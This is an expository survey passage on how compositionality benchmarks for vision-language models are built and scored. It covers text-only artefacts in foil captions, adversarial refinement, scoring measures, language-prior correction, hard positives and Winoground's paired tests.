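Three benchmarks from 2022 (ARO, CREPE and VL-CheckList) test compositionality, the ability to understand how the parts of a sentence combine, such as telling a girl in white facing a man in black from a girl in black facing a man in white. All three use rules to make their foils. VL-CheckList replaces words, ARO swaps or shuffles them, and CREPE replaces words, swaps them or adds a negation.

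These rules produce many foils that nobody would write. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, list examples such as "The grass is eating the horse" from ARO and "Empty zebras" from VL-CheckList. They ran two text-only models on the benchmarks. One, Vera, rates how plausible a statement is, and the other rates grammar. Each model's answer was the text it rated highest. On nine of the ten tasks, one of these two models beat all 17 versions of CLIP tested. The table shows six of the tasks.

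| Task | Chance (%) | Plausibility model (%) | Grammar model (%) | Best CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREPE, swapped words | 16.7 | 70.80 | 50.88 | 32.74 |
| CREPE, negation | 16.7 | 66.15 | 9.77 | 31.25 |
| ARO, shuffled COCO captions | 20 | 59.81 | 74.33 | 44.89 |
| ARO, attributes | 50 | 82.59 | 58.38 | 63.37 |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 50 | 85.72 | 68.50 | 77.04 |
| VL-CheckList, objects | 50 | 82.48 | 57.95 | 87.89 |

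The exception was VL-CheckList's object task, where recognising what is in the picture helps most.

Stronger language models do better still. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, gave ARO's shuffled captions to OPT, a text-only language model. For captions from Flickr30K, another set of captioned photographs, OPT picked the true one from five options 98.6% of the time. A vision-language model could therefore score nearly perfectly on these items just by preferring ordinary English.

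### Balancing the foils against two scorers

Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe to remove these artefacts. They asked ChatGPT to replace, swap or add something in true COCO captions while keeping the sentences fluent and sensible. The old rules had turned "Two adult bears play fight in the water" into a fight "in the soda", while ChatGPT put a flock of ducks in the water. SugarCrepe leaves out shuffled captions, which are almost never fluent, and negations, because the word "no" or "not" is enough to identify the foil. Hsieh and colleagues then checked the foils against the images by hand and discarded those that were still true.

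The last stage, adversarial refinement, discards items until the plausibility and grammar models can no longer tell captions from foils. It works as follows.

1. For each item, calculate two score gaps by subtracting the foil's score from the true caption's score, once for plausibility and once for grammar. A positive gap means that the model prefers the true caption.
2. Place each item on a square grid according to its two gaps. Hsieh and colleagues used 100 × 100 cells.
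3. Match each cell with the cell directly opposite it through the centre, where both gaps have the reverse sign.
4. Randomly discard items from the fuller cell of each pair until both contain the same number.

Here is an invented example with 92 items and only four cells. The numbers before and after each arrow are the counts before and after refinement.

| | Grammar model prefers true caption | Grammar model prefers foil |
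|---|---|---|
| Plausibility model prefers true caption | 50 → 10 | 20 → 12 |
| Plausibility model prefers foil | 12 → 12 | 10 → 10 |

The cell with 50 items lies opposite the cell with 10, so refinement keeps 10 items from each. It keeps 12 from each of the other two cells, leaving 44 of the 92 items and removing more than half. Before refinement, the plausibility model chose the true caption for 70 of the 92 items (76%), and the grammar model for 62 (67%). Afterwards, each model is right for 22 of the 44, exactly half.

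A fine grid also prevents a model from combining the two scores. Show the two texts of an item in random order, and let d be the pair of gaps between the first text and the second. If p is the distribution of gaps between true captions and foils, Bayes' rule gives

P(first text is true | d) = p(d) / (p(d) + p(−d))

Refinement makes p(d) and p(−d) equal, apart from small differences within a cell, so this probability is always one half, and no rule that uses only these two gaps can do better than guessing.

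On the final 7,512 items, the plausibility model scored between 49.2% and 49.6% on each type of foil, and the grammar model scored 50%. These scores show that the algorithm worked as intended, but because it selected items to produce them, they are not independent evidence that the wording doesn't give the foils away. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark may contain artefacts other than the two they removed.

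### Training on foils, re-evaluated

The artefacts had also affected research on how to improve the models. One popular method, NegCLIP, had produced large gains by training CLIP to reject foils made by rules like those in the benchmarks. Hsieh and colleagues tested whether the gains carried over to SugarCrepe. For a fair comparison, they rebuilt the older kinds of foil from COCO captions and gave models two options per image. All the models in the table are the same version of CLIP, fine-tuned on COCO with different foils.

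| Foils used in fine-tuning | Old-style replacements (%) | SugarCrepe replacements (%) | Old-style swaps (%) | SugarCrepe swaps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.06 | 84.76 | 68.81 | 70.83 |
| Replacements | 94.51 | 88.27 | 90.04 | 74.89 |
| Swaps | 82.88 | 85.54 | 94.48 | 76.21 |
| Negations | 77.24 | 84.97 | 68.91 | 70.29 |
| Human score, for comparison | 95.33 | 98.67 | 100 | 99.50 |

Fine-tuning with replacement foils raised accuracy by more than 17 points on old-style replacements, almost to the human level, but by only 3.5 points on SugarCrepe's replacements. The model without foil training already scored 84.76% on SugarCrepe's, which left less room for improvement. This accounts for little of the difference, because the training removed about three quarters of the errors on the old items and less than a quarter of those on SugarCrepe.

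Training on replacements also raised the score on old-style swaps by 21 points, although the training data contained no swaps. The simplest explanation is that the model learned to reject odd sentences, which replacements and swaps both produce. Negation is an even clearer example, because training on negated foils raised accuracy on negated test items from 61.19% to 99.54% but had almost no effect on anything else. The model probably learned to treat any caption containing "no" or "not" as false.

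Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the older benchmarks hugely overestimated the method. Some of the drop could instead occur because any trained model does best on items that resemble its training data. The smaller gains on SugarCrepe may be real progress or may come from cues that the refinement did not remove.

### Other scorers find what the filters missed

Later audits found many such cues. Lin and colleagues paired SugarCrepe's captions with images of random noise and tested BLIP, a vision-language model that can generate captions. They counted an answer as correct when BLIP was more likely to generate the true caption than the foil. BLIP scored 75.9% on replacements, 77.1% on swaps and 70.9% on additions, while the two models used for filtering scored about 50%. BLIP was trained on a huge number of image captions, so it may have given higher probability to captions that sound typical.

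Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, examined 17 benchmarks and ran text-only models on several, including SugarCrepe. One of these models was LLaMA-2, a general language model with 13 billion parameters. They scored each caption by both the total and the average log-probability of its words. They also trained a small language model only on captions, first from the web and then from COCO.

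| SugarCrepe items | CLIP (%) | LLaMA-2, total (%) | LLaMA-2, average per word (%) | Caption-only model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object added | 77.2 | 92.0 | 16.3 | 98.1 |
| Attribute added | 68.2 | 93.6 | 51.6 | 99.2 |
| Object replaced | 90.9 | 46.3 | 43.2 | 71.1 |
| Attribute replaced | 80.0 | 59.0 | 55.3 | 74.8 |
| Relation replaced | 69.2 | 67.4 | 63.6 | 81.7 |
| Objects swapped | 61.4 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 72.4 |
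| Attributes swapped | 64.0 | 69.5 | 71.5 | 78.8 |
| Average | 72.9 | 70.9 | 52.5 | 82.3 |

The caption-only model beat CLIP on five of the seven types and by more than nine points on average. It averaged 78.8% even before training on COCO captions.

In 2,754 of SugarCrepe's items, more than a third of the benchmark, the foil adds an object or attribute to the true caption. This usually makes the foil longer, so a model can do well by always choosing the shorter text. Each extra word lowers a text's total log-probability, which explains why LLaMA-2 scored above 90% when texts were compared by that total. SugarCrepe's refinement balanced the plausibility and grammar of these items but not their length.

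With per-word averages, LLaMA-2 scored only 16.3% on added objects. Because there are two options, reversing every choice would give 83.7%. A text-only score far below 50% is therefore also a sign that the foils can be spotted without the image.

Udandarao and colleagues also tested two models similar to SugarCrepe's grammar model. All three are built on DistilBERT, but these two were trained on paraphrase tasks instead of grammar. On foils that add an object, the grammar model scored 46.2%, and the other two scored 88.5% and 96.6%. Balancing a test against one model therefore does little to prevent even a very similar model from spotting the foils without the image.

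Cues in the captions affect the results more for some types of foil than for others, and an average over all seven types hides this difference. On replaced objects, CLIP scored almost 20 points higher than the caption-only model, which is good evidence that it used the image. On added attributes, the caption-only model scored 99.2%, so even a perfect score would be almost no evidence that a model used the image.

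Formatting can also reveal which caption is the foil. In *BiVLC*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2024) extended SugarCrepe by generating an image for each foil. They first standardised capital letters and final punctuation, because human COCO captions vary in both and could otherwise be told apart from generated text. Their results also suggest how much the language prior had helped Open CapPa, a model that generates captions. It scored 90.59% on SugarCrepe, ahead of every CLIP model they tested, but fell behind all of them when models also had to match the foils to their own images.

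Foils that can be spotted without the image can still be hard for some models. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (Beňová, Gregor and Šimko, 2026) compared SugarCrepe's foils with wrong captions that other models had retrieved from a pool of 24,789 COCO captions. SugarCrepe's foils were harder to reject for all six models tested. These models score how similar an image and a text are, and may not pick up the cues that a language model would use.

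#### A successor balanced against three scorers

Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues introduced SCoDA, a benchmark that uses a similar remedy, in *Where Does Composition Break?* (2026). They composed captions from lists of the objects, attributes and relations in photographs, had GPT-4o-mini make the wording more natural, and made each foil by replacing one element. They then used two language models to compute the likelihood of each caption and foil, and discarded pairs whose likelihoods differed too much.

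This filter was loose. For relations, it allowed a log-likelihood difference of up to 8, so one text could be almost 3,000 times as likely as the other. After filtering, GPT-2, which was not used in the filter, still scored the true caption higher than the foil for about 75% of the full captions with a replaced relation.

Gandhi and colleagues then removed items until Vera, GPT-2 and a grammar model all scored close to 50%. This left only 27% to 45% of the full-caption items, depending on the type of caption. People answered about 94% of a sample correctly, so the remaining items are mostly sound. But the reported text-only scores come from the same three models used to remove items. There is no result for a text-only classifier trained on the items, so SCoDA could still contain learnable cues like those in FOIL-COCO.

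### Which checks to run, and in what order

In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a way to look for learnable cues even when a benchmark has no training data. They split the test items into five parts, train a text-only model on four of them, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until every item has a score from a model that did not train on it. They use this cross-validation to examine the benchmark, not to produce a model for use.

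They developed the method for question-answering tests, where it found cues that a model had missed before training on the test questions. Without images, the language model Qwen2-7B scored close to the 25% chance level on two benchmarks. It scored 25.5% on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, which has spatial questions about videos, and 24.2% on MMStar, whose builders selected questions that require the image. Training the model on some of each benchmark's questions and testing it on the others raised these scores by 13.6 and 5.4 points respectively. VSI-Bench had many more patterns to learn than MMStar, though the scores before training were similar. The whole procedure took 36 minutes on one GPU for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions.

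Even this method gives only a lower bound on how well foils can be spotted without the image, since a better classifier might spot more of them. For foil tests, it makes sense to start with the check that takes the least effort and fix the problems it finds before moving on.

1. **Compare frequencies.** Count how often each word occurs in true captions and in foils, and compare length, capital letters and punctuation as well. This would expose "sheep" in the invented example and the extra length of SugarCrepe's added items. It cannot detect an absurd swap that keeps the same words.
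2. **Compare perplexities.** Score every caption and foil with several language models, including one trained on captions, and use both totals and per-word averages. Report each type of foil separately, and investigate scores well below 50% as well as those above it. At least one of the models should have played no part in making or filtering the foils.
3. **Train a text-only classifier with cross-validation.** A bag-of-words model is a good start because it is easy to see which words it relies on, and a fine-tuned language model can then look for subtler patterns. All captions and foils for the same image should stay in the same part of the data, or the classifier may recognise a foil by comparing it with a caption it saw in training.

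Removing items changes the balance of those that remain, so the builder has to repeat the checks after each round. If some cues cannot be removed, the builder should report the best text-only score for each type of foil next to the vision-language models' scores.

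## Scoring a foil test

A model's accuracy on a foil test can depend heavily on the scoring method. Lin and colleagues scored BLIP in three ways on ARO's shuffled Flickr30K captions, where a model has to pick the true caption from five. BLIP was right 41.7% of the time when they compared its separate encodings of the image and the text, and 51.3% of the time when they used its classifier for whether an image and a caption match. It was right 99.5% of the time when they chose the caption that BLIP was most likely to generate for the image.

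### One set of scores, six results

The same matching scores can also produce different results. Suppose a model scores each text between 0 and 1 and accepts it as true if the score is above 0.5. Here are invented scores for four photographs, each with a true caption and a foil.

| Photograph | True caption | Foil |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on a sofa | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Two cups | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Man on a ladder | 0.70 | 0.60 |
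| Empty street | 0.55 | 0.20 |

Six common measures give these results.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a threshold | Texts on the correct side of 0.5 | 5 of 8 (62.5%) |
| Accuracy on true captions | True captions above 0.5 | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Accuracy on foils | Foils below 0.5 | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Smaller of the two precisions | True captions among accepted texts (4 of 7), or foils among rejected texts (1 of 1), whichever is lower | 57% |
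| Pairwise ranking accuracy | Photographs whose true caption outscores its own foil | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Area under the ROC curve | Comparisons of any true caption with any foil in which the caption scores higher | 12 of 16 (75%) |

Half the texts are true captions and half are foils, so accuracy with a threshold is the average of the accuracies on the two groups. This average does not show that the model accepts almost every text, much as the models tested on FOIL-COCO did.

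The ROC curve plots the share of true captions the model accepts against the share of foils it accepts as the threshold varies. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen true caption scores higher than a randomly chosen foil, so 50% is chance level.

In the example, this area is smaller than the ranking accuracy because some photographs have high scores for both texts. The dog's foil, at 0.85, scores higher than the true captions of two other photographs, and no single threshold would classify more than six of the eight texts correctly. Pairwise ranking compares only texts for the same photograph, so a perfect ranking score shows that the altered words move the score in the right direction, but not that the model could detect a false caption without the true one for comparison.

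Scoring also needs a rule for ties. The formula Parcalabescu and colleagues give for VALSE counts a tie as correct, so a model that gave every text the same score would get 100%. But their results tables describe a strict comparison, under which the same model would get 0%.

They report the smaller of the two precisions to expose models that judge nearly every text the same way. But their published "precisions" behave like accuracies on true captions and on foils, because their average equals the threshold accuracy. For the invented model, the smaller of these accuracies is 25%, which reveals the problem much more clearly than 57%.

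### VALSE results from 2021 to 2026

On VALSE's existence items, LXMERT scored 78.6% by pairwise ranking but only 55.8% with a threshold. It tended to reject captions, accepting 41.6% of the true ones and rejecting 70.1% of the foils. ViLBERT, also from 2019, tended to accept captions on the sample from FOIL-COCO. It ranked 86.9% of the pairs correctly, but it accepted 98.8% of the true captions and rejected only 12.9% of the foils, for a threshold accuracy of 55.9%.

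Parcalabescu and Frank found a more extreme case in ALBEF, a 2021 model with a classifier that judges whether an image and a caption match. They tested several fine-tuned versions on COCO photographs paired with either the right caption or a random one. A version fine-tuned to retrieve images accepted 95.9% of the right captions and rejected 99.6% of the random ones. A version fine-tuned to answer questions accepted 99.9% of the right captions but rejected none of the random ones, and its ranking accuracy was 33.4%, worse than guessing.

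That second version still answered 76.0% of VQA v2 questions correctly. Fine-tuning had probably changed the network so that the matching classifier no longer worked. A foil test that relies on such a classifier reveals little about whether the model uses the image when it answers questions.

The best model in the original VALSE study was ViLBERT 12-in-1, a version of ViLBERT fine-tuned on 12 tasks. It averaged 75.1% by ranking, compared with 64.0% for CLIP, 63.7% for the original ViLBERT and 59.6% for LXMERT. Its results varied widely between phenomena.

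| Items | Ranking (%) | Threshold (%) | True captions accepted (%) | Foils rejected (%) | Area under ROC curve (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 95.6 | 89.0 | 85.0 | 93.1 | 96.3 |
| Plurality | 72.4 | 62.0 | 90.7 | 33.4 | 67.4 |
| Counting, balanced | 76.7 | 64.9 | 64.3 | 65.6 | 72.0 |
| Spatial relations | 67.7 | 53.4 | 93.5 | 13.3 | 55.8 |
| Actions, verb replaced | 65.9 | 57.3 | 66.7 | 47.8 | 61.3 |
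| Actions, participants swapped | 58.9 | 52.2 | 66.8 | 37.6 | 55.0 |
| Coreference, standard | 75.7 | 54.4 | 92.9 | 15.8 | 59.8 |
| Sample from FOIL-COCO | 86.9 | 71.5 | 94.3 | 48.8 | 81.0 |

Parcalabescu and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could recognise which objects were present but struggled with how those objects were related. This judgement can depend heavily on the measure. In the coreference test, changing "yes" to "no" moved the score in the right direction for three quarters of the items, but rarely far enough for the model to reject the foil.

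Newer models do much better on most of these phenomena. In *FewMMBench*, Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on several benchmarks, including VALSE. They showed each model an image with the caption and the foil and asked it to choose.

- **Plurality:** Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 91% with a few solved examples in the prompt, up from 72.4% for the best model of 2021.
- **Actions:** Many models exceeded 90%, and Idefics3-8B got every item right after eight solved examples. No model had scored above 75.6% on either kind of action item in 2021.
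- **Coreference:** The stronger models often exceeded 90%, compared with a best score of 75.7% in 2021.
- **Counting:** The best models scored between 74% and 77%, about the same as ViLBERT 12-in-1. The comparison is rough, because Dogan and colleagues combined VALSE's items with counting questions from another benchmark.

All 26 models have at most 9 billion parameters, so these results probably understate what the largest models can do. The high scores on actions are weaker evidence of image use than they seem. Even GPT-2 could detect many of these foils from the wording, and the language models inside these newer systems are much stronger. The gains on plurality and coreference are more convincing because GPT-2 scored little better than chance on both.

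### Scoring models that write text

A tester can ask a model that generates text whether a caption describes the image. This works like a threshold test, except that the tester cannot see the threshold. A model that tends to agree with users will output "yes" for both true captions and foils, so the tester should report accuracy on each separately. If the probability of "yes" is available, it can serve as a matching score for pairwise ranking.

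A tester can also label the two texts A and B and ask the model which one fits the image, as Dogan and colleagues did. This risks position bias, a tendency to prefer one label or place in the list. Suppose a model recognises the true caption in 60% of items and answers "A" in the rest. If the true caption is A half the time, the model will score 80%. If the tester asks again with the order reversed and gives credit only when both answers are right, the score falls to 60%. Under this stricter rule, random guessing scores 25% and always answering "A" scores 0%.

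The tester also has to work out which option each reply chose. Dogan and colleagues used a program that searches each reply for an answer, which they acknowledge can misread unexpected replies. Without examples in the prompt, a version of Qwen2-VL-2B that had not been trained to follow instructions averaged 18.4% on their benchmark. Guessing would average at least 25%, since every question had two to four options. With four solved examples, the same model averaged 62.2%. Many of its failures without examples were therefore probably due to replies that weren't in the expected form.

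Ranking the options by perplexity avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to write a reply. This changed some results greatly. On questions about the order of events, Idefics2-8B did only moderately well when it wrote its answers but scored above 95% by perplexity after seeing eight solved examples. The written answers may have understated how well the model used the images, or the right options may have been easier to predict from their wording. Running the same test without images would help distinguish between these explanations.

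### Correcting for the language prior

Lin and colleagues call their own probability-based measure VisualGPTScore. For a caption T with words w_1 to w_n and an image I, the probability is

P(T | I) = P(w_1 | I) × P(w_2 | w_1, I) × … × P(w_n | w_1, …, w_(n−1), I)

They average the logarithms of these factors to limit the effect of length. The result still includes the language prior, and a common caption can outscore a rarer one that fits the image better. Their correction divides by a power of the caption's probability without the image:

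corrected score = P(T | I) / P(T)^α

Giving the model one to three images of random noise provides an estimate of P(T). The formula leaves the score unchanged when α = 0, and when α = 1 it measures how many times more likely the caption is with the image than without it.

For example, suppose that a photograph shows people posing in a kitchen, and that a model assigns these invented probabilities.

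| Caption | P(T \| I) | P(T) | Ratio (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are cooking in a kitchen | 0.006 | 0.003 | 2 |
| People are posing in a kitchen | 0.004 | 0.001 | 4 |

The uncorrected score is higher for "cooking", the more common activity in kitchens. The image doubles the probability of that caption but quadruples the probability of "posing", the true caption, so the corrected score is higher for "posing". Any α above about 0.37 reverses the choice.

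The best α depends on where the captions and foils come from. Lin and colleagues assume that a caption such as "a white duck" describes the same kinds of image in training and in the test, but that some captions may be more common in one than in the other. Bayes' rule then gives

P_test(T | I) ∝ P_train(T | I) × P_test(T) / P_train(T)

If each caption is as common in the test as it was in training, the last two factors cancel and α should be 0. If all the candidate captions are equally likely before the model receives the image, P_test(T) is constant and α should be 1. A value of α between 0 and 1 covers the cases in between.

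The table shows BLIP's accuracy with no correction, with full correction, and with the α that worked best for each set of items. The first column of results uses only noise images, so it shows how accurate the model can be from the wording alone.

| Items | Chance (%) | Noise images (%) | α = 0 (%) | α = 1 (%) | Best α (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, shuffled Flickr30K captions | 20 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 44.5 | 99.5 |
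| ARO, relations | 50 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 68.1 | 89.1 |
| ARO, attributes | 50 | 80.7 | 95.3 | 87.9 | 95.4 |
| SugarCrepe, replacements | 50 | 75.9 | 93.3 | 83.2 | 95.1 |
| SugarCrepe, swaps | 50 | 77.1 | 91.0 | 85.5 | 92.4 |
| SugarCrepe, additions | 50 | 70.9 | 91.0 | 85.9 | 97.4 |

The correction helps most when all the candidates are natural sentences but some are more common than others. When BLIP had to find the right caption for a photograph among those in COCO's test set, full correction raised its accuracy from 19.7% to 46.2%. BLIP's classifier for matching images with captions still did much better, at 71.9%.

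Full correction hurts results on shuffled captions because a nonsensical foil has a tiny P(T), and dividing by it greatly raises the foil's score. The best setting for these items is therefore close to no correction. It gives 99.5%, but BLIP did only 0.4 points better with the real image than with noise. Choosing α to suit the benchmark can hide a fault in its foils.

The correction can also hide a fault in the model. A model that writes "cooking" in captions for photographs of people posing will still do so even if its corrected score is high. For a test of image use, reporting the results for noise images, α = 0 and α = 1 together is safer than reporting only the best one.

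### Adding true captions with different wording

None of these measures rules out that a model has simply learned to reject altered sentences, because every altered sentence in an ordinary foil test is false. In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) added a second true caption to each item by altering the first without changing its meaning.

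One test takes captions and foils from VL-CheckList and ARO and adds a second true caption to each pair. For "cutting board next to pan", the foil is "cutting board far from pan" and the new true caption is "cutting board near pan". Handwritten replacements like this one, for 14 relations and 24 attributes, gave 27,443 items. Another 28,748 items swap phrases. For "the crouched cat and the open door", the foil is "the open cat and the crouched door" and the new true caption is "the open door and the crouched cat".

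A model gets credit only if both true captions outscore the foil. Two of the six possible rankings put the foil last, so chance is 33.3%. Kamath and colleagues also measured brittleness, the share of items in which the foil ranks between the two true captions, where chance is also 33.3%. The table gives their results for replacements. All the models are versions of CLIP, and all but the first had further training with foils.

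| Model | Original caption outscores foil (%) | Both true captions outscore foil (%) | Brittleness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 23.2 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 | 21.5 |
| SVLC | 76.6 | 44.5 | 39.9 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 40.1 |
| Kamath and colleagues, foils only | 73.9 | 55.7 | 21.0 |
| Kamath and colleagues, foils and true rewordings | 69.0 | 58.0 | 16.9 |
| People | 97 | 97 | 0 |

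Some drop from the first column of results to the second is expected, since the rule is stricter. Even with random scores, accuracy would fall by 16.7 points, more than CLIP's did. DAC-LLM's fall of 38.7 points is far larger. Its training had raised accuracy by 26 points on the ordinary test but by only about two on the stricter one.

DAC-LLM ranked the original caption above the foil but the true rewording below it in 38.7% of the items, and did the reverse in only 1.4%. For CLIP, the figures are about 15% and 8%. DAC-LLM had apparently learned to give altered captions low scores, whether or not they were still true. Its average matching score was 0.160 for original captions, 0.134 for foils and 0.131 for true rewordings.

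Kamath and colleagues then trained CLIP on COCO captions, each paired with one foil and one true rewording. This gave the best result in the table, but it was still 39 points below people. Training on the rewordings without foils taught the model that alterations never matter, and its accuracy on the ordinary test fell slightly below the original CLIP's.

This test catches models that reject every altered sentence, but not models that reject only odd ones. A text-only model could recognise "the open cat and the crouched door" as nonsense and accept both true captions, so the foils still need the checks for textual giveaways.

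*SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to 4,757 items from SugarCrepe, whose foils are more natural. It left out the foils that add an object or attribute. A language model reworded each true caption, another instance of the same model checked that the meaning had not changed, and two people corrected the results. One photograph has the true caption "A tractor and two boats beside the water" and the foil "A tractor and two boats far from the water". The rewording is "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water", which is true but shares fewer words with the original caption than the foil does.

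Again, both true captions must outscore the foil. On most types of foil, the best models scored 10 to 50 points below people. They did best when the foil replaced an object, and most did very badly when it swapped objects or attributes. For models that write text, *Sensitivity of Generative VLMs to Semantically and Lexically Altered Prompts* (2024) puts all three captions in one prompt and varies the wording of the instruction.

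Dumpala and colleagues also ran a version without images, which tests whether a model's text encoder places the two true captions closer to each other than to the foil. They concluded that the text encoders were the main obstacle to better scores. A model can therefore fail the version with images because it represents the sentences poorly, even if it encodes the image well.

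## Pairing two captions with two images

A model can pass a foil test by favouring one wording. Pairs of images, as in VQA v2, prevent this, but a model may still score one image higher than another for almost any text. Tests that pair two captions with two images guard against both problems.

### One sentence with two images

*Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding* (Hendricks and Nematzadeh, 2021) introduced SVO-Probes, a dataset that pairs each sentence with an image that fits and at least one that doesn't. The wrong image differs in the subject, the verb or the object. For a sentence about a girl lying on grass, the wrong image might show a puppy lying on grass, a girl sitting on grass or a girl lying on a beach. The dataset covers 421 verbs and has over 48,000 image-sentence pairs.

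A pair counted as accepted if the model's score was at least 0.5, so a model that accepted both images lost credit even if it scored the correct one higher. The main model, similar to ViLBERT, accepted 93.8% of the matching pairs but rejected only 34.8% of the mismatched pairs. It rejected 52.4% of the pairs with a wrong object, 39.5% of those with a wrong subject and 27.8% of those with a wrong verb.

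When trained on COCO captions instead of web captions, the same model accepted fewer of the matching pairs (75.2%) but rejected far more of the mismatched ones (60.9%). Hendricks and Nematzadeh suggest that web captions often fit their images only loosely, and that models trained on them therefore learn to accept captions that are slightly wrong.

*Beyond Image-Text Matching* (2024) tests verbs on the same data without a matching classifier. It hides a true caption's verb and checks whether that verb is among the model's five most probable words. The test drops the second image, however, so a model may be able to guess the verb from the rest of the caption.

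### Winoground

Each item in *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) pairs two photographs with two captions that use the same words in a different order. In one item, the captions are "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants", and each caption fits one of the photographs. Four experts in vision and language research wrote the captions and chose the photographs for all 400 items.

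A model scores how well each caption matches each image. Of the four scores, a and d are for the right pairings, and b and c are for the wrong ones.

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | a | b |
| Image 2 | c | d |

Thrush and colleagues report the share of items that pass each of three tests.

- **Text score:** each image gets a higher score with its own caption than with the other one (a > b and d > c).
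- **Image score:** each caption gets a higher score with its own image than with the other one (a > c and d > b).
- **Group score:** all four comparisons come out right.

#### Why separate preferences score zero

Suppose that a model's matching score is the sum of an image term u(I) and a caption term v(C). The caption term might reflect how common the wording is, and the image term how typical the photograph is. To pass the text test, the model needs

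u(I_1) + v(C_1) > u(I_1) + v(C_2) and u(I_2) + v(C_2) > u(I_2) + v(C_1)

The image terms cancel, which leaves v(C_1) > v(C_2) and v(C_2) > v(C_1). These cannot both be true, because the model prefers the same caption for both images. The caption terms likewise cancel in the image test, so the model's text, image and group scores are all zero. If the score depends on the caption alone, u is zero and the same proof applies.

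To pass, a model's preference between the captions has to change with the image. The interaction term measures this change by subtracting the wrong pairings from the right ones:

interaction = a + d − b − c

It is always zero for a model that adds separate terms, a fact that the EMAP method also uses. The model's overall preferences are

caption preference = (a + c) − (b + d)

image preference = (a + b) − (c + d)

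The interaction plus the caption preference equals 2(a − b), and the interaction minus the caption preference equals 2(d − c). An item therefore passes the text test exactly when the interaction is larger than the absolute value of the caption preference. It passes the image test when the interaction is larger than the absolute value of the image preference, and the group test when the interaction is larger than both absolute values.

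Here is an invented example.

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Image 2 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Caption 2 scores higher for both images, and image 1 scores higher for both captions, so the text, image and group scores are all zero. The interaction is 0.58 − 0.56 = 0.02, so the correct pairings score slightly higher overall, but the model's caption preference (0.06 in size) and image preference (0.10) are larger.

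#### Chance levels

If all four scores are random and independent, a > b and d > c each have a probability of 1/2. These comparisons share no scores, so the chance level for the text score is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The image score has the same chance level for the same reason.

An item passes the group score when a and d are the two highest of the four scores. There are six ways to choose which two scores are highest, all equally likely, so the chance level is 1/6. It is not 1/16 because the four comparisons share scores.

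### Scores below chance

Thrush and colleagues found that people easily passed most items, while no model's group score reached chance.

| | Text score (%) | Image score (%) | Group score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| Random scores | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |
| VinVL | 37.75 | 17.75 | 14.50 |
| FLAVA, matching classifier | 32.25 | 20.50 | 14.25 |
| CLIP | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
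| LXMERT | 19.25 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| VisualBERT | 15.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 |

With 400 items, random scores would give a group score below 13% only about once in 40 runs. VinVL's result could be due to chance, but CLIP's is clearly worse than chance. When scores are random, the interaction is as large on average as the preference for one caption or the preference for one image, so a group score well below the chance level of 16.67% suggests that one of these preferences usually outweighs the interaction.

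CLIP's text score was above chance but its image score was far below, so its bigger problem was preferring the same image for both captions. Its scores depended heavily on the image, but too little on whether the image matched the caption. A low group score therefore doesn't prove that a model relies on its language prior.

Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2025), in *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality*, found that SigLIP 2-Giant, a newer model that works like CLIP, chose generated images over photographs almost regardless of the caption. They used the BiVLC items that swap words, each of which has a photograph and a generated image. The model chose the right image for 97.8% of the captions that belonged to generated images, but for only 10.9% of those that belonged to photographs. Its group score was 7.8%.

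The opposite problem can occur when two images look alike. Thrush and colleagues found that most of the models they tested had a group score of zero on Winoground items whose photographs came from the same series. They suggest that the image encoders could not distinguish the photographs, so the models always favoured the same caption or image.

The human scores probably underestimate how well people would do if they saw both images and both captions together. At least ten workers judged each combination of caption and image separately, and the share who said the caption matched the image became the matching score. All ten accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both images in its item, although the experts had judged one image a better fit.

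### Items that test other skills

In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) examined all 400 Winoground items and found several sources of difficulty besides understanding word order.

- **Small details:** in 38 items, something essential is blurry, tiny or hard to see. CLIP's group score on these items was zero.
- **Ambiguity:** a caption may fit both images, or neither very well, so the right answer is clear only when all four parts are visible together.
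- **Unusual content:** some images are unrealistic, and some captions are awkward, such as "the water rests below the sail".
- **Outside knowledge:** one item requires a model to read the French words for "hot" and "cold".

Other items are easier than intended because the swap changes a word's meaning instead of rearranging the scene, as with "banana split". These were the only type of item on which CLIP beat chance on all three scores. The remaining 171 items had none of these features, and Diwan and colleagues consider them direct tests of how a model combines words.

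Restricting the test to these items raises scores only slightly. Miranda and colleagues report that CLIP's group score rose from 8.75% on all 400 items to 9.36% on the 171, and SigLIP 2-Giant's rose from 13.25% to 15.20%. The flawed items are therefore not the main reason for the low scores.

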